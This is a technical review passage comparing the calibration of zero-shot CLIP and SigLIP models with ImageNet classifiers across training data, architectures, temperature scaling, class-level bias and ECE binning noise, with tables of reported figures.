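In *A Closer Look*, Tu and colleagues compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models and 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet with 127 other ImageNet classifiers. Some of the 127 were trained only on ImageNet (the "standard" models), others were first pretrained on a much larger dataset such as ImageNet-21k, and eight had contrastive pretraining on images without captions. To test calibration, they computed each model's ECE and NLL on the ImageNet validation set and six shifted sets (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, and the video frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust). They used OpenAI's 80 prompt templates for the zero-shot models.

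The supplement, in which Tu and colleagues list every checkpoint, shows how the 51 zero-shot models divide by training data.

| Training data | Checkpoints | Image encoders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's WIT | 12 | ResNets; ViTs up to L/14 |
| LAION-80M | 9 | ViT-B/32, B/16 and L/14 |
| LAION-400M | 11 | ViTs up to L/14; one ConvNeXt |
| LAION-2B | 16 | ViTs up to bigG/14; ConvNeXts |
| LAION-Aesthetic | 3 | ConvNeXts |

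Tu and colleagues plotted each model's calibration error against its accuracy and looked for groups of models that departed from the trend. They inferred that a dataset influences calibration if the models trained on it formed such a group.

Before any rescaling of confidence, the CLIP models trained on WIT and those trained on LAION tended to fall in separate regions of the plots. Among the LAION models, two with similar accuracy could have quite different calibration if they were trained on different subsets. The models trained on LAION-80M, the smallest subset, were much worse calibrated than the standard ImageNet models. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* reports the same pattern and again finds CLIP models with a higher ECE than standard ones.

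These results are published as scatter plots, which show the direction of the differences better than their size, but a small additional experiment by Tu and colleagues gives a point of reference. They tested three models pretrained as masked autoencoders (MAE), networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of images. Without temperature scaling, the MAE models were better calibrated than the CLIP models trained on LAION and worse calibrated than those trained on WIT (OpenAI's checkpoints). Whether CLIP appears better calibrated than MAE therefore depends on which CLIP checkpoints are compared.

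The 2021 finding may therefore be true of OpenAI's models but not of others, which is how Tu and colleagues interpret it.

### Other differences between the WIT and LAION models

It is less certain that the data separates the clusters, because the image encoders differ too. All the ResNets in the list are OpenAI's, while all the ConvNeXts and all the ViTs larger than ViT-L/14 were trained on LAION. The difference between the WIT and LAION clusters could therefore be due to architecture rather than data.

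A fairer test would compare OpenAI's three ViTs with their LAION-400M counterparts from the same list, which includes ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, each with WIT, LAION-80M, LAION-400M and LAION-2B. WIT and LAION-400M are about the same size, so this would hold both the encoder and the number of pairs fixed. Tu and colleagues reason from whole clusters and do not compare these matched models directly.

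The 51 checkpoints also provide fewer than 51 independent observations. OpenAI's 12 entries come from nine released networks, because three appear twice under slightly different names. Ten of the LAION-400M entries form five pairs of checkpoints saved one epoch apart. Near copies have nearly the same calibration, so they make a cluster look better supported than it is.

The LAION-80M models, which are the strongest evidence against CLIP, differ from the others in training schedule as well as data. Their file names list 3, 13 or 34 billion image-text pairs seen during training, which means up to 425 passes over the same 80 million pairs. The learning rate and batch size also vary. The models' poor calibration could come from the small number of distinct images, the repetition, or both.

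Once Tu and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each model, the zero-shot CLIP models followed a common trend. So the choice of training dataset may mostly affect how sharp a model's probabilities are overall, which a single number can correct. Without that correction, the difference in calibration remains.

### Two architectures, each trained both ways

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared far fewer models but matched them more closely. They used a supervised and a CLIP-trained version of two architectures of similar size, ViT-B/16 with 87 million parameters and ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. The supervised models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The CLIP models came from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP models on public data. They were trained on LAION-400M and classified images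 zero-shot.

Vishniakov and colleagues measured ECE with 15 bins on the ImageNet validation set and on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. They chose ImageNet-R as the shifted set because the CLIP models are more accurate on it than the supervised models. All figures below are percentages.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ECE on ImageNet | ECE on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, supervised | 85.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
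| ViT-B/16, supervised | 85.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 67.0 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | 66.3 | 8.5 | 14.1 |

The CLIP models were overconfident on both test sets. The bars in their reliability diagrams lie consistently below the diagonal, so errors in different bins do not cancel, and the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is about as large as the ECE. The CLIP-trained ViT was right 67 per cent of the time on ImageNet, so its mean confidence must have been about 74 per cent. The supervised models were slightly underconfident, most clearly on ImageNet-R.

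Vishniakov and colleagues use these figures to dispute the emphasis on architecture. For a given training method, switching architectures changed the ECE by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, switching from supervised to CLIP training raised the ECE by 3 points for the ViT and 6 for the ConvNeXt. On ImageNet-R, the increases were 9 and 11 points, respectively. They conclude that "training data and objectives could be more influential factors" than architecture.

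The careful wording is warranted because the CLIP models differ from the others in training data, objective, the use of a text encoder, and the lack of final fine-tuning on ImageNet labels. Vishniakov and colleagues acknowledge that, because they used released models, they could not control the number or quality of images each one had seen. The experiment is decent evidence that architecture isn't the main cause of the difference between these four models, but it cannot show that the cause is web data rather than CLIP's loss function or the absence of fine-tuning.

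The comparison also does not refute the 2021 claim that CLIP is well calibrated *given its accuracy*. The CLIP models are 18 to 19 points less accurate on ImageNet than the supervised ones, and the comparison includes no supervised model with an accuracy of about 67 per cent and a lower ECE than CLIP's. On ImageNet, the supervised models are more accurate and have lower ECE, so a user who only needs ImageNet's classes has no reason to prefer these CLIP models.

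This objection is weaker on ImageNet-R. The CLIP models are more accurate there, yet their ECE is three to five times as high, so low accuracy can't explain it. In Minderer and colleagues' terms, though, neither kind of model dominates the other there, since each is better on one measure.

The comparison also depends on which supervised model is used, because ImageNet classifiers, like CLIP models, vary too much in calibration to be judged as one group. Vishniakov and colleagues report an ECE of 2.5 per cent for their supervised ConvNeXt-B, while Hekler and colleagues found 9.4 per cent for one of the same size with similar pretraining. Had Vishniakov and colleagues used a checkpoint with an ECE close to 9.4 per cent, the CLIP-trained ConvNeXt, at 8.5 per cent, would have been slightly better calibrated on ImageNet.

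### OpenAI's checkpoints and OpenCLIP's

Vishniakov and colleagues' CLIP models looked much worse calibrated than those in the 2021 study by Minderer and colleagues. They suggest this is "presumably" because the 2021 study used OpenAI's checkpoints, while theirs used OpenCLIP's. The two groups of models were trained with the same method but on different data. OpenAI never released its training set, WIT, so OpenCLIP used LAION instead. A difference in calibration between the two groups would fit the separate clusters that Tu and colleagues found.

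Vishniakov and colleagues offer this as a guess and do not measure OpenAI's ViT-B/16. More recent figures allow a rough check. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* reports that this model has an accuracy of 66.7 per cent on ImageNet and an ECE of 1.98 per cent. The ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M has almost the same accuracy, 67.0 per cent, but an ECE of 7.3 per cent.

| ViT-B/16 trained on | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Mean confidence (%) |
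|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's WIT | 66.7 | 1.98 | Between 64.7 and 68.7 |
| LAION-400M | 67.0 | 7.3 | About 74.3 |

The last column follows from the other two, since the confidence gap can't exceed the ECE. The LAION model is right about as often but is at least 5 points more confident. This is the closest to a matched comparison in the published numbers. It removes the accuracy gap and the difference in architecture, the two main weaknesses of the comparisons above, and it supports the explanation that Vishniakov and colleagues gave.

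It is still a comparison across two studies. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* used the single prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and Tu and colleagues found that a single prompt tends to give a lower ECE than all 80. Prompts could therefore explain part of the 5-point difference, but probably not all of it. When the same study varied the wording of the single prompt, five of its templates gave average ECEs ranging from 4.5 to 6.5 per cent on four shifted versions of ImageNet. Differences in binning could also explain a little of the gap.

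The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the images and captions. OpenAI and the OpenCLIP project trained their models separately, and any difference in their settings could affect how far apart the class similarities end up. A higher mean confidence can come from a larger logit scale or from wider differences between similarities, and these figures do not distinguish the two. The comparison does establish fairly firmly that architecture and accuracy together do not determine a CLIP model's calibration.

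### Larger models trained on 2 billion pairs

Part of the main result in the study by Vishniakov and colleagues reverses for the larger CLIP models in its appendix, which were trained on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M. The table compares their ECE, in per cent, with that of supervised models in the same size class.

| Architecture | CLIP, on ImageNet | Supervised, on ImageNet | CLIP, on ImageNet-R | Supervised, on ImageNet-R |
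|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, large | 1.7 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| ConvNeXt, huge | 1.9 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| ViT, large | 3.0 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| ViT, huge | 3.1 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 3.7 |

On ImageNet, all four extra CLIP models are better calibrated than their supervised counterparts. Vishniakov and colleagues say in their introduction that supervised models are better calibrated, but on ImageNet this holds only for the base-sized models. They compare ConvNeXt with ViT when discussing the extra models, but don't comment on the reversal. On ImageNet-R, the supervised models are much better calibrated at every size.

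The ECE of the CLIP-trained ConvNeXt on ImageNet fell from 8.5 per cent for the base model to 1.7 per cent for the large one, and that of the ViT fell from 7.3 to 3.0. The large models were trained on five times as much data, which could explain the improvement and would fit what Tu and colleagues found for the LAION subsets. But the large models also have more parameters and are 8 to 12 points more accurate on ImageNet. Size alone seems an unlikely cause, since Galil and colleagues found that larger zero-shot CLIP models tended to be worse calibrated, though they tested only nine such models.

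A ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B and a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M, both in the list that Tu and colleagues used, could help separate the effects of data quantity and model size. The ViT-B/16 should be nearly as well calibrated as the large models in the table if more data is responsible, and the ViT-L/14 should be if size is responsible. Vishniakov and colleagues kept to LAION-400M for their main comparison because OpenCLIP offered few ConvNeXts, and most of those had no ViT counterpart with the same data, size and accuracy.

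Whatever the causes, calibration varies widely among CLIP models trained on LAION. In one study that measured them all the same way, their ECE on ImageNet ranged from 1.7 to 8.5 per cent. By comparison, Minderer and colleagues treated differences of about 1 point between model sizes in the same supervised family as meaningful. A result for one open CLIP model is therefore a poor guide to another, even if both were trained on LAION.

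This matters for methods that use zero-shot confidence as a target. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* adjusts an adapted model so that its confidence returns to the zero-shot level. A method in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) similarly moves the average spread of the probabilities back towards that of the zero-shot model. The zero-shot confidence of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is a good target on ImageNet, where it is off by about 2 points, but the same procedure applied to the LAION-400M version would aim for a confidence that is 7 points too high.

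### Newer contrastive models

OpenAI's and LAION's CLIP models are no longer the most accurate of their kind, so it would help to know whether their successors are better calibrated. The most detailed recent calibration figures are for SigLIP, a Google model trained with a different loss. CLIP's loss uses a softmax to normalize each image's scores across all the captions in a batch, whereas SigLIP's uses a sigmoid to score each image-caption pair separately. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* tested SigLIP zero-shot on ImageNet and four datasets with distribution shifts.

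| Test set | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 68.4 | 7.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.3 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 66.6 | 7.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 45.1 | 15.9 |

SigLIP is 9 points more accurate on ImageNet than OpenAI's ViT-B/16, but its ECE is more than twice as high, so a newer and more accurate model is not always better calibrated. Across ImageNet and ten more specialised datasets, the average ECE is 5.1 per cent for SigLIP and 4.3 per cent for OpenAI's model. Nearly all of the difference comes from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images on which SigLIP has an ECE of 16 per cent. Without EuroSAT, both models average about 4.0 per cent, though SigLIP is much better calibrated on photographs of cars, for example, and much worse on UCF101, a dataset of human actions.

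The large LAION-2B models are a closer comparison for SigLIP because their ImageNet accuracy, about 75 per cent, is nearly the same. Their ECE is lower on ImageNet, at 1.7 and 3.0 per cent against SigLIP's 4.5, but much higher on ImageNet-R, at 8.0 and 9.4 per cent against 1.4. The figures come from different studies, and SigLIP differs in both training data and loss, so the cause of these gaps is unclear. SigLIP's ImageNet-R result does show that a contrastive model trained on web images can have a low ECE on artistic renditions.

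Tang and Jacob (2025) argue in *Language as a Label* that the sigmoid loss should harm calibration. SigLIP is trained to score each image-caption pair independently, so they expect its scores to be flatter across classes, with a smaller lead for the top class. They also state that a single temperature corrects SigLIP's calibration less well than CLIP's. Their evidence is weak because they used 285 photographs of people sitting, standing or moving, SigLIP did little better than chance among the three classes, and their tables give accuracy and F1 scores, not calibration error.

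SigLIP's results on ImageNet also give some reason to doubt that its scores are too flat. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* applied test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the prompt for each image to make predictions more confident. SigLIP's ECE rose from 4.5 to 6.6 per cent, although its accuracy improved slightly. This suggests that it was already overconfident, since extra confidence should have lowered the ECE of an underconfident model. On ImageNet-R the ECE fell from 1.4 to 0.7 per cent, so SigLIP may have been slightly underconfident there.

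As of October 2026, there appear to be no published zero-shot ECE figures on ImageNet for SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 (which Tang and Jacob tested for accuracy), or Perception Encoder, a more recent family of image-text models from Meta. SigLIP 2's calibration can't be reliably inferred from that of the original SigLIP. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports higher zero-shot accuracy than SigLIP at every size and attributes the especially large gains of its smaller models to distillation. In the survey by Galil and colleagues, distillation improved the calibration of ImageNet classifiers more than any other training method they compared. A zero-shot test of the released SigLIP 2 checkpoints could begin to show whether it does the same for a contrastive model.

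## The view that CLIP is better calibrated once its confidence is rescaled

Raw calibration error varies too much among CLIP models to support a general comparison with ImageNet classifiers. Tu and colleagues identify training data as the key influence on this error, but they also found that zero-shot CLIP models follow a common trend once each has its own fitted temperature. This suggests that part of the raw error comes from a badly set scale, the number that multiplies a model's image-text similarities. The similarities themselves may still contain good information about how confident the model should be. On this view, the fair comparison is made after fitting a single temperature to each model, and CLIP models are then better calibrated than ImageNet classifiers.

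This view is compatible with the evidence that many CLIP models are poorly calibrated as released, because it concerns how much calibration error remains after rescaling and how well the same rescaling works on new images and classes.

### One temperature, fitted on ImageNet

In *A Closer Look*, Tu and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on half of ImageNet's validation images, then tested the model at that temperature on the other half and on the shifted sets. After this rescaling, the zero-shot CLIP models had lower calibration error than other models of similar accuracy, by both ECE and NLL.

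CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet did not share the zero-shot models' calibration advantage, even though they had learned from the same kind of web images and captions. Web pretraining alone therefore does not produce the advantage. It also does not seem to depend on a particular dataset, since the WIT and LAION models followed the same trend. It may depend more on how a zero-shot model builds its classifier, taking the class vectors directly from the text encoder without fitting them to labelled images.

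The fitted temperatures also lowered the CLIP models' calibration error on the harder images of ImageNet-A, but did not clearly lower it for the other models. ImageNet-A is biased against ImageNet classifiers, because its makers chose images that one such classifier got wrong, but CLIP's advantage at equal accuracy also appeared on ImageNet-V2.

### An average ECE of 0.05 against 0.15

These results come from scatter plots, but in *An Empirical Study*, Tu and colleagues quantify the difference, this time with 35 image-text models and 24 ImageNet classifiers. Twenty-three of the 35 are CLIP models from the OpenCLIP collection, including OpenAI's and several trained on LAION. The rest include SigLIP and BLIP, whose training method cleans up noisy web captions. Thirteen of the classifiers were trained only on ImageNet, and the other eleven were pretrained on larger datasets. Tu and colleagues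 again fitted the temperatures on half of ImageNet's validation images and computed ECE with 15 equal-mass bins.

Before temperature scaling, some ImageNet classifiers had a lower ECE than the image-text models. After scaling, the average ECE was 0.05 for the image-text models and 0.15 for the classifiers, whose average had risen. Evidently, a temperature that suits a classifier on ImageNet can worsen its calibration on other data.

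The two averages accompany a figure with three test sets: the held-out half of ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Tu and colleagues do not explain how they combined the three, so we can infer little from the averages about any one of them. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) gives separate results for ordinary ImageNet images, and also used half the validation set to fit the temperatures. With one temperature per model, three of OpenAI's CLIP models had an average ECE of 1.89 per cent, and five families of ImageNet classifiers had averages between 2.65 and 4.09 per cent. CLIP's lead was between 0.8 and 2.2 percentage points, far less than the 10 points in the pooled averages.

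The pooled difference must therefore come mainly from the shifted sets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. If the three sets count equally, and the classifiers in *An Empirical Study* had an ECE of about 0.035 on ImageNet itself, their ECE on the two shifted sets would need to average about 0.21 to reach 0.15 overall.

On ordinary ImageNet images, OpenAI's models were better calibrated than the classifiers before rescaling, and rescaling shrank that advantage. OpenAI's models started with an ECE of 1.96 per cent, so rescaling hardly changed it. The classifier families started between 4.40 and 16.46 per cent, and rescaling brought them much closer to CLIP. The idea that rescaling reveals a hidden advantage fits the LAION models better, because their raw confidence was often much too high.

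### Temperatures from other tasks

An ImageNet classifier has no outputs for another dataset's classes, so its temperature is normally fitted on images of ImageNet's own classes. A zero-shot model needs only new prompts to cover those other classes, so its temperature can be fitted on any labelled images. In *An Empirical Study*, Tu and colleagues tested how well a temperature fitted on a different dataset works.

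They fitted temperatures on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and on the photographs in DomainNet, which has 345 classes. Temperatures from either dataset considerably lowered the ECE of the image-text models on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Some error remained, but models with higher average confidence after this correction tended to be more accurate, with linear and rank correlations above 0.90. Someone with no labels for a new task could therefore use average confidence to choose between models.

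The level of detail in the class labels made little difference. Tu and colleagues took four groupings of ImageNet classes from the BREEDS benchmark, in which a broad class such as "bag" covers narrower ones such as "backpack". They fitted temperatures on photographs with broad labels and tested on sketches with narrow ones, then did the reverse. Calibration improved considerably in both directions, though not quite as much as when the fitting and test labels were equally detailed.

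The temperature also did not need to be refitted for different prompts. The number of prompts affects how well calibrated CLIP looks, but a temperature fitted with only "a photo of a" and the class name worked for the other handwritten prompts and for descriptions written by GPT-3, a language model. It even worked for two CLIP models whose prompts had been trained on labelled ImageNet images. Their ECE on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 0.036 and 0.032 to about 0.007, while on ImageNet-V2 it started below 0.02 and barely changed. For both models, the published ImageNet-R figures after scaling match the ImageNet-Sketch figures to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

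Tu and colleagues then varied the number of images used for fitting. Averaged over ten random draws, the ECE levelled off at 40 to 50 images, close to its value with the full set. This held even on ImageNet, where 50 images leave at least 950 classes without an example. A single draw could give a higher ECE, because small samples are noisy. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time, its accuracy on 50 images has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

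CLIP's ability to use a temperature fitted on other classes is more distinctive than its need for few images to fit one. Few images are probably enough for any model, because temperature scaling fits only one number. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reports that extra images brought no benefit when fitting a temperature for a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet.

A temperature fitted on one dataset does not always work well on another. Tu and colleagues measured how much the fitting and test images differed using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of image features. This distance alone only weakly predicted the error that remained after rescaling, and the similarity of the class lists also mattered. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reports that OpenAI's models had a raw ECE of 1.96 per cent on ImageNet but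 10.37 per cent on CIFAR-100. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-100 cut the CIFAR-100 figure to 2.54 per cent. A temperature fitted on ImageNet changed the ImageNet figure so little that it was presumably close to 1. If so, it would have left most of the error on CIFAR-100.

Finally, Tu and colleagues fitted a temperature without any real labelled images. GPT-3 wrote descriptions of each class, and the image generator Stable Diffusion turned them into pictures whose labels were known in advance. One picture per narrow class was enough, which meant 68 pictures for the Living17 grouping. The table gives the results on ImageNet-Sketch, averaged over the models. The last two columns show the average absolute confidence gap in percentage points.

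| Grouping | ECE before | ECE after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity13 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 15.21 | 5.07 |
| Entity30 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 16.12 | 3.57 |
| Living17 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 21.90 | 11.45 |
| Nonliving26 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 12.73 | 5.29 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.07 | 16.49 | 6.35 |

Calibrating on synthetic pictures often worked better than calibrating on real photographs. It worked less well when Tu and colleagues generated the pictures from the broad class names, with five per class. The ECE on Living17, which covers living things, stayed at 0.12, so synthetic calibration is not reliable enough to use without a check on real images.

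### Why one number can be enough

Write $c_k(x)$ for the cosine similarity of image $x$ to the prompt for class $k$. With a logit scale $s$ and a temperature $T$, the odds that zero-shot CLIP gives between classes $a$ and $b$ are

$$\frac{p_a(x;T)}{p_b(x;T)} = \exp\left(\frac{s}{T}\,\bigl[c_a(x) - c_b(x)\bigr]\right) .$$

The ratio $s/T$ determines how much a difference in similarity changes the predicted odds. If the true odds follow the same formula with a different ratio, every predicted probability is wrong for the same reason, and a single value of $T$ corrects them all.

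Suppose two images have two candidate classes each, and the leading class is ahead by 0.02 in the first image and 0.05 in the second. At a scale of 100, the confidences are 0.88 and 0.993. If the right scale is 50, they should be 0.73 and 0.924, so the model is overconfident by 15 points on the first image and 7 on the second. Setting $T = 2$ corrects both because it halves the scale, whereas subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence would not.

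The remaining classes do not appear in the formula, so a temperature learned from ten classes can in principle carry over to a thousand others. In practice, this depends on the encoders, because a lead of 0.05 may be better evidence among ten very different objects than among a hundred breeds of dog.

The synthetic-image results suggest that the errors had a common cause. Before scaling, the table's ECE and confidence gap are almost equal in size, for example 0.16 and 16.12 points for Entity30. So within each model, nearly all the bins erred in the same direction, which is the kind of error a temperature can remove. The table does not give the direction, but Vishniakov and colleagues found their LAION models overconfident throughout, so overconfidence is more likely. The two figures still match after scaling, so most of the remaining error also had one direction. A temperature fitted on the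 sketches would probably have removed much of it.

### Bias towards particular classes

A single temperature rescales every class equally, even though CLIP tends to score some classes higher than others. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2022) found in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* that, of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, "fig", the fruit, had the highest average similarity to the images. They suspect that web captions often use "fig" as an abbreviation of "figure", so CLIP learned to associate the word with many kinds of pictures. They could not check this without access to OpenAI's private training data.

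Other classes score too low because of their names. CLIP assigned 96 per cent of the images labelled "tusker" to other elephant classes such as "Asian elephant", and 91 per cent of those labelled "screw" to "metal nail". Ge and colleagues attribute these errors to uneven naming, since "tusker" omits the word "elephant" and "screw" omits "metal".

Temperature scaling cannot correct such predictions, because it never changes the order of the classes. It can also produce a low ECE while leaving the confidences wrong. Suppose a model labels 100 images "Asian elephant" and 100 images "airship", all with a confidence of 0.7, and 50 of the first group and 90 of the second are right. Overall accuracy is 70 per cent, so the ECE is zero, yet the model is overconfident by 20 points on the first group and underconfident by 20 points on the second. If the logits follow the same pattern in both groups,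 any temperature will give both groups the same confidence.

A model can therefore have a low ECE after scaling and still have large calibration errors for individual classes. Those errors are hard to measure. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* notes that a test set of 25,000 ImageNet images has only about 25 predictions per class, too few to spread over 15 bins.

Better prompts can reduce the bias. Ge and colleagues selected images for which CLIP's prediction changed when they changed the prompt or flipped the image. With bare class names, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 classified only 21.6 per cent of these correctly, compared with 64.2 per cent of all images. Adding the names of broader and narrower categories raised the figure to 38.7 per cent. Averaging the usual 80 prompts instead raised it to 41.1 per cent, and combining the two methods raised it to 42.1 per cent. Studies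 that use all 80 prompts, as Tu and colleagues mostly did, therefore avoid some of the bias.

Ge and colleagues also used the AUROC to test how well CLIP's scores separate right predictions from wrong ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The highest similarity gave an AUROC of about 0.7, while agreement across prompts and flipped images gave more than 0.8. The comparison makes CLIP's confidence look worse than it is, because it uses the highest similarity instead of a softmax probability. A word like "fig" can be fairly similar to every picture, and the softmax partly corrects for this by comparing the classes on the same image. For the same model, *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reports an AUROC of 0.81 with the softmax probability.

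### Calibrators with more than one parameter

Correcting individual classes takes more parameters. Vector scaling gives each class its own adjustment, and Dirichlet calibration also lets each class's adjustment depend on the scores of all the classes. Histogram binning sorts predictions into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin, without rescaling the logits.

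Vector scaling, Dirichlet calibration and histogram binning all work poorly with 1,000 classes. With 25,000 images for fitting, vector scaling has about 25 per class, and *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* found that it overfits. Dirichlet calibration failed on CLIP, leaving it with an ECE of 32 per cent. Histogram binning normally treats each class as a separate yes-or-no problem, with about 25 positive examples and 24,975 negative ones, and it left CLIP with an ECE of 7.16 per cent.

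The same paper proposes a remedy, Top-versus-All, which replaces the thousand problems with the single problem of whether the model's top prediction is right. Fitting the calibrator then directly penalizes confidence in wrong predictions. For vector scaling, the method also adds a penalty that keeps the class multipliers close to 1. The table gives the ECE on ImageNet in per cent. The temperature column uses the ordinary method, and the last two columns use Top-versus-All.

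| Models | No correction | One temperature | Vector scaling with penalty | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 1.96 | 1.89 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| ResNet | 15.26 | 2.65 | 1.67 | 0.55 |
| EfficientNet | 15.72 | 3.48 | 1.26 | 0.43 |
| ConvNeXt | 16.46 | 3.67 | 1.37 | 0.52 |
| ViT | 4.40 | 4.09 | 2.02 | 0.52 |
| Swin | 5.85 | 3.63 | 1.70 | 0.48 |

CLIP has the lowest ECE in the first three columns and the highest in the last. The differences in the last column are at most 0.37 points, too small to matter to most users, but they show that CLIP's lead on ImageNet depends on the recalibration method. After scaling with a single temperature, the classifiers still had calibration error that a more flexible method could remove.

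Vector scaling offers some evidence that class-level bias matters more for CLIP than for the classifiers. Without the penalty, it gave a higher ECE than a single temperature for all five classifier families, but a lower one for CLIP (1.63 versus 1.89 per cent). With the penalty, it raised the AUROC of the three CLIP models by 2.2 to 2.6 points compared with a single temperature, while the classifiers' AUROC changed by between +0.3 and −1.5 points. This pattern would be likely if CLIP consistently scored some classes too high or too low. However, vector scaling can change the predicted class, so part of the improvement may come from different predictions.

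More flexible calibrators also have drawbacks. Histogram binning with ten bins can produce only ten different confidence values, which makes it harder to rank predictions by confidence. Its ImageNet results come from test images drawn from the same set as the images used to fit it. Under distribution shift, Tu and colleagues found that the image-text models remained better calibrated than the ImageNet classifiers after histogram binning, vector scaling or spline fitting, which draws a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy. Spline fitting, like temperature scaling, could also be fitted on some classes and applied to others. Histogram binning and vector scaling could not, because in the form tested they have separate parameters for each class. About 100 images were enough for spline fitting and histogram binning, while vector scaling needed about 5,000.

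### Does a correction from labelled data count?

If a model's probabilities are calibrated only after someone fits a temperature on labelled images, pretraining did not calibrate the model. The logit scale is learned during pretraining, so a bad scale is a fault of the pretrained model. Raw ECE is the relevant measure for anyone who uses a downloaded checkpoint's probabilities directly, and many LAION models do poorly on it.

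Tu and colleagues acknowledge that image-text models "are not inherently calibrated", but they could reply that the correction is simple and needs little data. It adjusts one number using a few dozen images, and sometimes no real images from the task. The classifiers were also rescaled, using images from their own training distribution, so unequal access to labels cannot explain CLIP's lower calibration error on the shifted sets.

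That reply is a convincing reason to prefer CLIP when the test images will differ from those available for fitting the rescaling. It is less convincing for ordinary ImageNet images, where CLIP's lead after scaling is small and disappears with histogram binning. It also doesn't show that web data produced the advantage, because the scaled comparison is still between zero-shot models and models trained on ImageNet's labels.

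## Does the choice of measure decide which model looks better calibrated?

After temperature scaling, OpenAI's CLIP models have an ECE less than one percentage point lower than that of some ImageNet classifiers on ordinary ImageNet images. A difference that small could come from how researchers measure calibration. They choose how many bins to use, whether to report ECE or another score, which classes to count on the shifted test sets, and which prompts to give CLIP. Most of these choices can reverse a close ranking, but few could explain a five-point gap.

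### Two errors in every ECE estimate

The true ECE compares confidence with accuracy at every exact confidence level. A test set rarely has enough images at any one level, so papers group images into bins and report an estimate. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors within a bin can cancel out, and that sampling makes each bin's averages inexact.

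Suppose a bin holds 200 images with a confidence of 90 per cent and 200 with a confidence of 70 per cent, and the model is right on 80 per cent of each group. It is 10 points overconfident on the first group and 10 points underconfident on the second. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 80 per cent, so the errors cancel and the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Cancellation within bins can only make the ECE too low.

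Small samples have the opposite effect. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten images a confidence of 0.7, it will often be right on six or eight of them instead of seven. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so these chance differences count as miscalibration in either direction.

Narrower bins hide fewer errors but contain fewer images, which makes the noise worse. Minderer and colleagues derive the size of the noise for a version of ECE that squares each gap, because squares are easier to handle than absolute values. Let $A$ be 1 if a prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $C$ be its confidence. For a bin with $n_i$ images, the squared gap is too large on average by

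$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[C] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[C, A]\bigr) ,$$

where the variances and the covariance apply to images within that bin. If the bin's accuracy is $\alpha$, then $\mathrm{Var}[A] = \alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is largest at an accuracy of one half. A model that is right more than half the time therefore has less bias as it becomes more accurate. The covariance term lowers the bias further if the model is more confident on the images it gets right. Doubling the number of bins halves $n_i$ and so roughly doubles the bias of the squared measure.

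The number of bins can change a study's conclusion. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models that differed in size, pretraining data and training length. After temperature scaling, ECE and classification error were almost linearly related, but the number of bins determined whether the slope was positive or negative, so a researcher could conclude from the same models that accuracy harms calibration or that it helps. Extra bins add more bias to the ECE of less accurate models, which puts zero-shot CLIP at a disadvantage on ImageNet, where it is usually less accurate than the classifiers.

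### How much of a reported ECE is noise?

For a perfectly calibrated bin with accuracy $p$ and $n$ images, the measured gap is roughly normally distributed around zero, and its expected absolute value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins of equal size, while Tu and colleagues used 15 in *An Empirical Study*. The table shows the gap expected from chance alone with each number of bins.

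| Test images | Bins | Images per bin | Accuracy in the bin | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 40,000 | 100 | 400 | 0.70 | 0.018 |
| ImageNet, 40,000 | 100 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.009 |
| ImageNet, 25,000 | 15 | 1,667 | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| ImageNet-A, 7,500 | 100 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.046 |
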